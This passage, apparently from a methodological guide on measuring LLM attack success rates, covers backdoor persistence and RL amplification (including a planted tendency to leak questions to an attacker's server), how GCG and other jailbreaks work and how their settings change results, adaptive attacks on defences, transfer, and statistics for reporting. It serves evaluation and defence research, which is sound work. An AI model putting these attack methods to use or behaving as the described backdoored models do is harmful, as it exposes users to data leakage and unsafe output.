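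Two attacks with the same success rate right after poisoning can also fade at different speeds. Souly and colleagues used three different data mixtures to make Pythia switch to German almost every time, then continued training on clean text. The success rates fell along different curves, two of which crossed. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%. Those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a company that didn't know about the backdoor would be unlikely to train on them.

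Later training can also raise the rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, success was low right after the first stage of training because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. The backdoor appeared once they had learned it. Poison that described the behaviour survived much better than poison that demonstrated it. Similarly, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for software agents, how an attacker trains the backdoor can affect what is left of it after clean training.

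The largest increases come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces those that score well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* planted a tendency to send the user's question to a server the attacker controls. The server returned correct answers, so using it raised the model's score. Before reinforcement learning, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server for at most 0.2% of questions. Afterwards, it did so for about 98% of the training questions but only about 13% of questions from other sources. With a trigger, the rate on other sources was about 73%, compared with 7% when the trigger was absent.

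The same procedure failed to amplify a version of the backdoor with a weaker dose. An attack success rate near zero before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show whether the finished model will be safe. If a company applies such training before release, its users' risk is best measured after that training, on questions like the ones they ask.

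## Fixing the attack's settings and the target's configuration

Beyer and colleagues ran the jailbreak GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 requests from HarmBench and got a success rate of 91%. When their program mishandled one invisible token, the rate was 63%. The attack, the model and the number of search steps were the same, so a paper could have reported either figure as GCG's success rate on Llama 2.

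An attack's settings, such as how long it searches, and the target model's configuration can both change the success rate, even if the test requests, the judge and the number of attempts stay the same. Naming the attack and the model doesn't specify these settings or the configuration.

### Settings of the attack

GCG has most of the settings that matter. The text it adds to a request is usually 20 tokens long, and the search tries to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". It tracks its progress with a number called the *loss*, which falls as the phrase becomes more likely:

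loss = −log P(fixed phrase | request + added text)

At each step, GCG uses the model's gradient to find promising replacement tokens, tries 512 changed versions of the added text and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With the usual 500 steps, it runs the model 256,000 times per request. Using fewer steps or versions per step takes less computation but leaves more replacements untried.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) varied the number of attack steps and the number of answers sampled afterwards. They used 100 requests from HarmBench and scored the answers with StrongREJECT's judge.

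| Target | 5 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

After 250 steps, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when judged on one answer, but less safe when judged on 50. The additional steps mainly reduced refusals. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful hardly changed.

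One GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 answers. The 250-step search with one answer therefore takes as much computation as generating about 23,000 answers, and the five-step search with 50 answers takes as much as generating 510. On Llama 3.1, the five-step search had a success rate of 46%, compared with 37% for the 250-step search. Generating 50 answers to the plain request, with no added text, also gave 46%, so the five steps may have contributed nothing.

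For other attacks, a longer search can add attempts without improving the prompts. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues tested the prompts from each step separately, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts at later steps than at the first. One reason is that the starting text may already work well. AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates, which were so effective on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 that the search could improve them very little.

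The length of the added string matters because a longer string gives the search more tokens to change. In Phantom's retrieval tests, for example, longer strings failed much less often.

A time limit on the attack can make the result depend on the tester's hardware. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) stopped each GCG search after 24 hours, or earlier if the loss fell below a threshold. A faster computer completes more steps in that time, so the same limit produces a stronger attack.

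Some attacks also need a helper model to write prompts. In a rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target itself rewrites the request. When the model Qwen3-30B judged the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria, the attack succeeded on 64% of requests for Vicuna-7B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B may be better at resisting rewritten requests, or it may have been worse at rewriting the originals, and the success rate doesn't show which.

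Finally, tuning any of these settings on the test requests inflates the published rate. Suppose nine settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each on 50 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the nine rates will average about 60%. To guard against this, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sets aside 100 requests for tuning and forbids tuning attacks or defences on the other 410.

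### Tokens, templates and precision

The invisible token in the Llama 2 experiment represents a space. Llama 2 begins every answer with this token, but GCG's fixed phrase doesn't contain it unless the tester adds it. If the phrase lacks the token, the search has to make the space unlikely before it can make "Sure" likely, which is much harder than replacing one ordinary word with another. The software usually removes the space when it displays the answer, so a tester who reads only the text won't notice the problem.

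Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in six set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. They counted a request as a success if the text from any of the 250 steps worked.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16 bits | 77% |
| Hugging Face's | Strict | 16 bits | 85% |
| Meta's | From nanoGCG, a public version of the attack | 16 bits | 78% |
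| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16 bits | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16 bits | 47% |

The *chat template* is the standard text and markers that software puts around a user's message. The template from Meta, which made the model, differs from the one in Hugging Face's software for running it, so the model's exact input depends on which template is used.

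The *token filter* excludes attacks that nobody could send as text. GCG works directly on tokens, and it can produce a sequence that turns into different tokens when someone types it. The filter in nanoGCG checks for this but misses cases where the last characters of the added text merge with whatever follows. This made a difference of only one point here.

*Quantisation* lowers the precision by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the model slightly. Beyer and colleagues write that the attack's success rate was 14 points lower on the 8-bit model, but that comparison also changes the template. With Meta's template in both cases, the difference is six points. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so chance could explain most of the small differences in the table, but is unlikely to explain the 30-point drop without a system message.

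Lower precision can make a model easier to attack. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), Qwen3-4B complied with 36% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 44% at 4 bits. Adding text designed to exploit the difference in precision changed these rates to 33% and 46%. With a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, the gap was 35 points instead of 14, because many of the 4-bit answers sounded willing but contained nothing harmful. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that quantisation can weaken or strengthen refusals. A tester therefore can't correct a rate for precision by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

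### System prompts and filters

Companies that build a product on a language model usually give the model a system prompt describing its role and tone. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prompts affect jailbreaks even without mentioning safety. They developed attack texts under the default configuration and reused them unchanged with five system prompts, each giving the model a personality trait. They did this for three attacks on seven open models at temperature 0.

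A system prompt that made Llama 2 7B conscientious raised the success rate of an attack called LAA from 2% to 58%. The same prompt raised PAIR's success rate on that model by four percentage points and left AutoDAN's unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 54% by default to 2% with one of the five prompts. Harmful requests sent without an attack never succeeded under any system prompt, so testing only those would have missed these differences.

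At least one of the five prompts gave a higher rate than the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This is about what we would expect if the default were no different from the other five, since one of those five would then have the highest rate in 17.5 of 21 cases on average. The count therefore shows that rates vary with the system prompt, but it isn't evidence that models are unusually safe by default. Some of the drops may also occur because the attack texts were made for a different prompt. An attacker who developed a text against the actual system prompt might achieve a success rate above 2%.

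Park and colleagues explain the shifts with a *refusal direction*. Researchers find this direction by recording a model's internal activations (the lists of numbers it computes while reading) and subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The model usually refuses a request whose activations point strongly in this direction. A system prompt can move the activations along this direction before the attack text has any effect.

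A system prompt can also tell the model to be safe, and a separate filter can screen what users send. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 jailbreaks in *SoK* and measured how much each of these defenses reduced the success rate. The table gives the relative reduction, so 50% means the success rate halved.

| Attack | Safety reminder, Mistral 7B | Safety reminder, Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard filter, Mistral 7B | Llama Guard filter, Llama 3 8B |
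|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (persuasion) | 1% | 94% | 33% | 36% |
| Best-of-N | 1% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 15% | 78% | 25% | 0% |
| CipherChat (requests in code) | 55% | 100% | 90% | 22% |

The same reminder lowered PAP's success rate from 39% to 2.5% on Llama 3 but only from 60% to 59% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reminder does little for a model with weak safety training. The filter caught nearly all of the scrambled Best-of-N prompts but few of PAIR's, which read like ordinary language. Readers told only that the target "had a safety filter" therefore have little idea how much the filter lowered the rate.

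### Temperature and the length of answers

Temperature affects single answers as well as repeated ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When only the seed changed, the models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single answer matched the verdict from several answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Seeds shouldn't matter at temperature 0, because the model always picks the most likely token. The remaining switches must come from something else, such as rounding on the hardware or an inconsistent judge.

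Raising the temperature too far can lower the success rate. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times each, the success rate peaked near temperature 1 and then fell sharply as the answers became incoherent.

Testers also limit the length of answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases. A model may begin with "Sure, here is" and refuse two sentences later. If the limit cuts off the answer before the refusal, a phrase search counts it as a success. A judge that looks for harmful content could count a successful attack as a failure, because the harmful part may come after the cut.

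HarmBench limits the target's responses to 512 tokens, while Meade and colleagues stopped at 64. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish, as it would for a real user. This avoids choosing an arbitrary limit, but long responses take more compute to generate and judge.

### Models that change without notice

Outsiders can't check most of this configuration for a *hosted* model, which runs on its owner's computers. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 because they didn't know which system prompts and filters OpenAI used, and OpenAI might have blocked the attack without telling anyone.

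A small change to a model can be enough to stop an attack. *Snare* (2026) took texts that worked well on three families of open models and tried them on versions of the same models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and adds a small number of new parameters. The success rate fell to zero. Ordinary updates may have less effect, and this result doesn't show how often companies make changes that affect attacks. Testers can watch for such changes by sending the same set of harmless and harmful prompts at the beginning and end of an experiment. A clear shift in the answers would suggest that the model or its filters had changed, although a small one could be chance.

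### Trying an attack text on another model

An attack text *transfers* if it also works on a model other than the one it was developed on. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG, reported that GCG's texts transferred to many models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This led to a belief that such texts work almost everywhere.

Meade and colleagues tested this belief on 13 open models. They developed three texts on each combination of models that GCG's inventors had found to work best, and measured how much each text raised the success rate over plain requests. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Texts didn't transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

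Results also varied between runs. Of three texts developed jointly on both Llama 2 models, two got no harmful answers from either. A team that ran the search only once could easily have concluded either that GCG never works on these models or that it works well.

Even without transfer, GCG achieved an average increase of only four points for texts developed and tested on Llama 2 13B. Meade and colleagues needed a single text that worked on 25 requests, and they drew one answer per request. Beyer and colleagues reached 91% on the 7B version, but they allowed a separate text for each request and up to 250 tries.

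For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated far more texts: 100 for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, on each of four models. They then tried each text on the other requests. Some texts failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A better predictor was how far the text pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction v:

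push = a(request) · v − a(request + added text) · v

Here a(…) stands for the activations, and the dot is the dot product. If a request scores 8 on the refusal direction and the added text lowers this to 3, the push is 5. The same push may be enough for a request that starts at 4 but not for one that starts at 10, which fits the finding that many different texts can jailbreak some requests easily. Texts made on Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to break, transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B than texts made on Qwen did to Llama.

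A longer search on one request may make a text less useful on others. In *AnchorRep* (2026), texts with a high final loss succeeded on 71.3% of attempts with other requests, compared with 46.3% for texts with a low loss. The paper suggests that the low-loss texts had become too specialised. But a search can also be too short, since texts from searches of only 10 steps succeeded 30% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer for all 13 jailbreaks by creating prompts on four source models and trying them on three different target models. Average success ranged from 4% for CipherChat to 43% for an attack they call LLM-Adaptive. They also report a *transfer ratio*, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source model. DrAttack has the highest average ratio, 2.62, although it succeeded on only 11% of requests after transfer. Its ratio is high partly because it often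 failed on the source models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet it succeeded on just 2.5% of requests, so an 11% success rate elsewhere would give a ratio above 4. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without both success rates.

### New methods against untuned rivals

People who invent an attack know its settings well and usually try several before publishing. They often run older attacks with default settings, or with smaller budgets to save money. The new attack may then achieve a higher success rate because they tuned it more.

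In the test of nine settings by Maple and colleagues, the best setting beat the average by 29 points, so tuning only one of two equally good attacks could give it a lead that large. Defaults can also make an attack look less efficient than it is. Beyer and colleagues point out that papers usually run GCG for its full number of steps and then call it inefficient, even though it gets much of its success from far fewer.

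Nguyen and colleagues show how settings can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack initially led DeepInception, which hides requests in layers of fiction, by 32 points. Rewriting had five separate searches and up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception had one answer. When they cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five answers, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They changed the number of searches and the number of answers together, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

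Limited computing resources cause the same problem even when nobody intends to favour a method. PAIR normally allows up to 60 answers from the target, but Nguyen and colleagues allowed nine to fit the resources they had. They say they didn't try to reproduce published scores, but anyone who copied their rate for PAIR into a comparison with another method would make PAIR look weaker than it is.

For a fair comparison, researchers should tune every attack with the same budget, on requests that don't appear in the final test, and then run every attack with equal budgets. If that takes too many resources, Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, fixed the success rate at 50% and compared the computation each attack needed.

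### Fixed and adapted attacks

Tuning also matters in tests of defences, because the attacks usually predate the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes three attackers. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed web page. An adaptive attacker has up to 10 rounds against the defended agent and can revise the page after seeing each response. A transfer attacker reuses pages developed against another agent.

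A defence that seems to work against fixed attacks can fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

A fixed prompt tests only whether a defence stops that prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees the response can learn where the defence fails. Even a search such as GCG isn't enough if it ignores how the defence works. For example, developers trained the model R2D2 to resist GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, it also resists AutoDAN fairly well because both attacks aim for the same fixed opening phrases. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much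 less on those phrases.

Fixed attacks are still useful because anyone can send the same prompts to two versions of a model and compare the results, at little cost and without special skill. A rise in the success rate suggests that the new version has lost some protection. A fall is harder to interpret, because the developers may have trained the model on those prompts.

Adapted attacks come closer to the worst case, but their success rates depend on who adapts them and how much time and computation those people have. A high rate is strong evidence against a defence, but a low rate may only mean that the attackers gave up too early or chose the wrong approach. Defences are also hard to rank when each faces a different attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank defences, partly because they tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper.

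Testers can use fixed prompts to check whether an update made a model worse. To judge whether a defence will withstand a determined attacker, they need an attack adapted to that defence, along with a record of the attack's budget and what the attackers could see. If the testers publish their adapted prompts, others can rerun them exactly. But a later defence that blocks all of these prompts may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it, because the published set is fixed.

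## Working out how uncertain a rate is

Even with every setting fixed, 25 test questions give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate, because another 25 questions of the same kind would probably give a different result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in, say, 95% of samples. The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't correct for a biased judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress. It also has to match the claim, because an interval for one trigger word can be far too narrow for a claim about trigger words in general.

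### One rate

Suppose a poisoned document succeeds on 22 of 25 questions, or 88%. The textbook interval is the rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 75% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If the document succeeds on all 25 questions, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

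The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 22 of 25 it runs from 70% to 96%, and for 25 of 25 from 87% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of calculating uncertainty intervals on simulated test results. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely.

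Thornton gives intervals for some of the poisoning results on the security forum. Co-retrieval succeeded in 19 of 50 attacks, or 38%, with an interval of 26% to 52%. Overall, 3 of 50 attacks succeeded, or 6%, with an interval of 2% to 16%, so the true rate could be well over twice the measured rate.

These methods assume that the results are independent. Thornton's repeat on FEVER achieved co-retrieval in 25 of 25 trials, but the trials were five scenarios with five seeds each. If every seed within a scenario gives the same result, there are only five independent results, and the lower limit falls from 87% to 57%.

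### Answers, questions, triggers and corpora

Poisoning tests often have several such layers. Suppose a tester uses C corpora, T triggers in each corpus, Q questions for each trigger and R answers to each question. If σ² stands for the variance that each layer adds, then

variance of the mean = σ²(corpus) ÷ C + σ²(trigger) ÷ (C × T) + σ²(question) ÷ (C × T × Q) + σ²(answer) ÷ (C × T × Q × R)

Each divisor is the total number of units in that layer. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms and leaves the first two unchanged. (If the same T triggers appear in every corpus, the divisor of the trigger term is just T.)

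Chaudhari and colleagues reported refusal rates on Llama3-8B of 74.6%, 93.3% and 81.3% for three triggers, which average 83%. Each rate comes from 75 answers. If all 225 answers were independent, the margin would be about 5 points either way. If the three answers to each question always agreed, there would be only 75 independent results and the margin would be about 8.5 points.

We can also treat the triggers as a random sample from a longer list. The three rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.5 ÷ √3, or 5.5 points. Because three values give a poor estimate of the spread, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30. The margin is about 24 points, and the interval runs from about 60% to the maximum of 100%.

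Asking more questions would barely reduce the margin. If the answers are independent, chance in the answers explains only about a fifth of the variance between the three rates, so even unlimited questions would leave a margin of about 21 points. Spreading the same 225 answers over 15 triggers, with five questions each, would reduce the margin to about 7 points if the new triggers varied as much as these three.

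The 24-point margin is only an illustration, because hand-picked triggers like these can't give an interval for other triggers. The narrower margins are right for a claim about the average over these three names. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents.

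Extra data in one layer can make an interval more misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models judge the matches and took the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value. With 2,000 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt.

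Jailbreak requests can also come in groups, such as AdvBench's 24 requests about bombs. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for how similar the results are within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one. In small samples this correction isn't enough. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

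### Resampling whole triggers

A *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by simulation. With 20 triggers, a program draws 20 at random from the tester's list, allowing repeats, and averages all the answers to them. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Drawing individual answers instead would separate answers to the same trigger and usually make the interval too narrow.

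This method needs more than a few triggers. With the three refusal rates above, the chance of drawing "iphone" three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the chance is the same for "netflix". Since the program cuts off only 2.5% at each end, the interval runs from the lowest rate to the highest, 74.6% to 93.3%. That is less than half as wide as the interval from the standard error, and taking more resamples would not widen it.

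### Rates over many attempts

A tester who draws 1,000 answers to each of 100 requests still has only 100 requests. If 80 of them succeed at least once, the Wilson interval for similar requests is 71% to 87%, however many answers the tester drew to each.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the attempts also have to differ from one another. If an attacker sends an unchanged prompt to a model that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts achieve no more than one. The formula that computes a best-of-K rate from saved answers still produces a number in that case, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve.

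Feng and colleagues provide an interval for their prediction of the success rate after N attempts from the rate R(n) after n:

1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n ÷ N)^(α ± 1.96 × standard error of α)

The earlier example predicted a rate of 84% after 1,000 attempts from 60% after 100. If α = 0.4 has a standard error of 0.05, the interval for that prediction is 80% to 87%. This calculation treats the 60% as exact. But the 60% was measured on 159 requests, so as an estimate for similar requests it has a margin of nearly 8 points, and the interval for those requests should be wider. The formula also assumes that the curve has the right shape, which *Escaping Alignment* disputes.

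Feng and colleagues also tested how much data the prediction needs. Increasing the attempts per request from 50 to 200 reduced the average error for 1,000 attempts from 2.3 to 1.3 points. In another test, using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need for a 95% success rate. For three combinations of attack, target and judge, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

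### Two attacks on the same requests

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and attack B on 50 of the same 100. If a tester treats these as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the attacks could be equally effective.

A *paired* comparison compares the two attacks' results on each request. Requests on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't favour either one. Suppose A alone succeeds on 15 requests and B alone on five. If the attacks were equally good, each of these 20 requests would be like a coin toss, and there would be a 4% chance of a split at least this uneven. The margin on the difference is now under 9 points.

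If A alone had succeeded on 35 requests and B alone on 25, the totals would still be 60 and 50, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 25%. A reader who has only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

For example, the keyword-matching defence reduced co-retrieval from 19 of Thornton's 50 attacks to none. Thornton used a chi-squared test, which treats the two sets of results as separate samples. In a paired test, all 19 changes go in the same direction. If the attacks were independent and the defence had no effect, the chance of that would be about 1 in 260,000. Both tests support the same conclusion.

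Comparing many attacks increases the risk of a false alarm. The eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, a test at the 5% level would find a difference in one or two pairs on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 28, after which the 15-to-5 split above is no longer significant. Nguyen and colleagues ran their complete experiment once and don't claim that any of their differences are statistically significant.

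Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, ranked nine language models and corrected for multiple comparisons across all 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered analysis to more than two models at once.

### Reporting the best run

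Testers who run an attack several times and publish the best result will overstate its success rate. Messing gives the average excess when the runs differ only by chance:

excess = (average of the highest of K standard normal values) × (standard deviation of the runs)

The first factor is 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27.

The size of this bias varies greatly between attacks. Phantom's "amazon" runs on Gemma-2B had a standard deviation of 5 successes out of 25, so publishing the best of three would add about four successes and turn 80% into 97%. *SALSA* (2026), an attack that samples strings from a learned distribution, averaged 98.6% over five seeds on Llama 2 13B Chat, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The best of five such runs would be only about 1.3 points too high. But the seeds changed only the sampling, so the spread excludes any variation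 from retraining the string generator.

The best trigger's lead may be partly real. The refusal rate for "netflix" is 93.3%, which is 10 points above the average of the three refusal rates. Testing it on new questions would show how much of that lead was luck.

The same applies to an attack's settings. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a secret code and then sends the request in it. On Mistral 7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, while the average across all 36 was 15.9%. If all the settings were equally good, luck would put the best at most about 11 points above the average, so most of the 65-point gap is real. But another setting reached 80%, and a difference of one request is too small to show which is better.

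Messing also considers a case in which a developer privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. If one judge model and one prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 would add an estimated 56 rating points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce this to 32.

As with tuning, testers can avoid the bias by retesting the winner on new requests with new seeds. If they can't run a second test, they can publish the number of runs, the average and the range.

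### Planning triggers, questions and seeds

A small pilot supplies the numbers for a plan. If the rates for different triggers have a standard deviation s and the tester wants a margin of m points, the number of triggers needed is roughly

T ≈ (2 × s ÷ m)²

For s = 9.5 and m = 5, this gives about 14 triggers, or 17 with the larger multiplier for small samples. A pilot with three triggers is too small to estimate s, because if it measured a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the true one could be anywhere from 5 to 60. Ten triggers would give a much better estimate.

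The best number of questions per trigger depends on costs:

Q ≈ √((cost of a trigger ÷ cost of a question) × (variance between answers ÷ variance between triggers))

In the refusal example, the variance between answers is about 19 times the variance between triggers. If preparing a poisoned document takes as much work as asking 100 questions, the tester should ask about 44 questions per trigger. If it takes as much work as asking ten, about 14 are enough.

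Collecting several answers to each prompt makes a rate less uncertain when the model is inconsistent. *The Instability of Safety* found that 24.9% of harmful prompts got both refusals and compliant answers when the seed and temperature varied. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) divides the variance of a benchmark score into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, and repetition reduces only the first. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

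For an attack with a random search, two or three seeds per trigger in the pilot would show how much the runs differ. If the standard deviation is near Phantom's 20 points for "amazon", a single run per trigger is too noisy to describe that trigger. If it is near one point, the money is better spent on extra triggers than on extra seeds. Extra seeds can be expensive. *SALSA* reports that each would require 10,000 paid answers from a closed model.

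The same reasoning applies to judges. Messing estimated that, on the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

To compare two attacks, let d be the share of requests on which exactly one of them succeeds, and δ the difference the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, Miller's formula with one answer per request becomes

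n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

With d = 20%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 requests, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620, which is more than any of the five public lists compared earlier contains. Repeated answers can partly make up for a short list. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

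## Re-running a published attack

A team that re-runs a published attack rarely gets exactly the published success rate, so before the first run it needs to decide which claim it is checking and how large a difference would count against that claim. It can then match the paper's settings, run the paper's code or write its own version if that code is missing or broken, and look for the cause of any gap.

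In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 jailbreaks from the papers that introduced them. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) re-ran a 2023 attack that uses HotFlip to get a few passages retrieved for many different questions.

### Deciding what counts as agreement

One of the rebuilt jailbreaks, SATA-MLM, masks the words that would reveal a harmful request and has the model infer them. Its published success rate on GPT-4o was 68%, and the rebuilt version reached 88%. The new result supports the claim that the attack works more often than not, but not the claim that its success rate is about 68%.

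The same choice affects the verdict on all 30 attacks:

| Test of agreement between published and rebuilt rates | Attacks that pass, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Both on the same side of 50% | 29 |
| At most 10 points apart | 24 |
| At most 5 points apart | 18 |
| At most 2 points apart | 13 |

*Jailbreak Foundry* reports in its lay summary that its system usually matched the published rates. That is fair if a match means a difference of at most five percentage points, but not if the limit is two.

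A very small tolerance would reject accurate reproductions as well as faulty ones. If two runs of the same attack each use 50 separate requests and the true success rate is 90%, chance alone makes their results differ by about five percentage points on average. The difference is smaller if both runs use the same requests and the model answers them consistently.

### Matching the settings

The team next lists the model version, test requests, judge, number of attempts and attack settings used to produce the published rate. Papers often leave some of these out. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, some of which make results harder to reproduce. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

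A published formula can leave out a step needed to reproduce a result. StrongREJECT's judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 for being specific and for being convincing, and a program has to convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a thesis describing their experiments leaves this conversion out of its equation. They count scores above 0.5 as successes, so someone who averaged the unconverted ratings would count every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, because each would score at least 1.

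Some settings are no longer available. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge three attacks whose inventors had used human judges. For another attack, ABJ, they replaced a helper model because they couldn't access its provider. Such substitutions are often unavoidable, but each could cause a gap between the published and new success rates, so the team should record it before seeing the new rate.

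### Running the authors' code

Running the original code avoids many guesses, if the code exists and works. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined papers from November 2022 to November 2024 on jailbreaks, hidden instructions and false statements by language models. They found accessible code for 87% of 31 benchmark papers but only 44% of 382 other papers, a group that includes most papers introducing new attacks.

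Two researchers then tried to run the benchmark code on a server with four A100 chips, allowing up to four hours for set-up and repairs. They reported that 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, which fits 12 of 31. Four of the 31 had no public code, so the share among the 27 with code was probably 44%. Only 16% had faultless installation instructions.

Missing version numbers are a common cause of failure. Some programs require OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, and version 1.0 changed the commands that older programs use. Each user then has to find a fix, so two teams that both report using the authors' code may have run slightly different programs. Chu and colleagues warn that different fixes may produce different results, although they don't measure how often this happens.

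A team can limit this problem by installing library versions from the time of the paper, changing as little as possible and publishing the changes. If the released code includes an example with its expected output, the team can use it to check that the program still works before running a full test.

### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by AI agents

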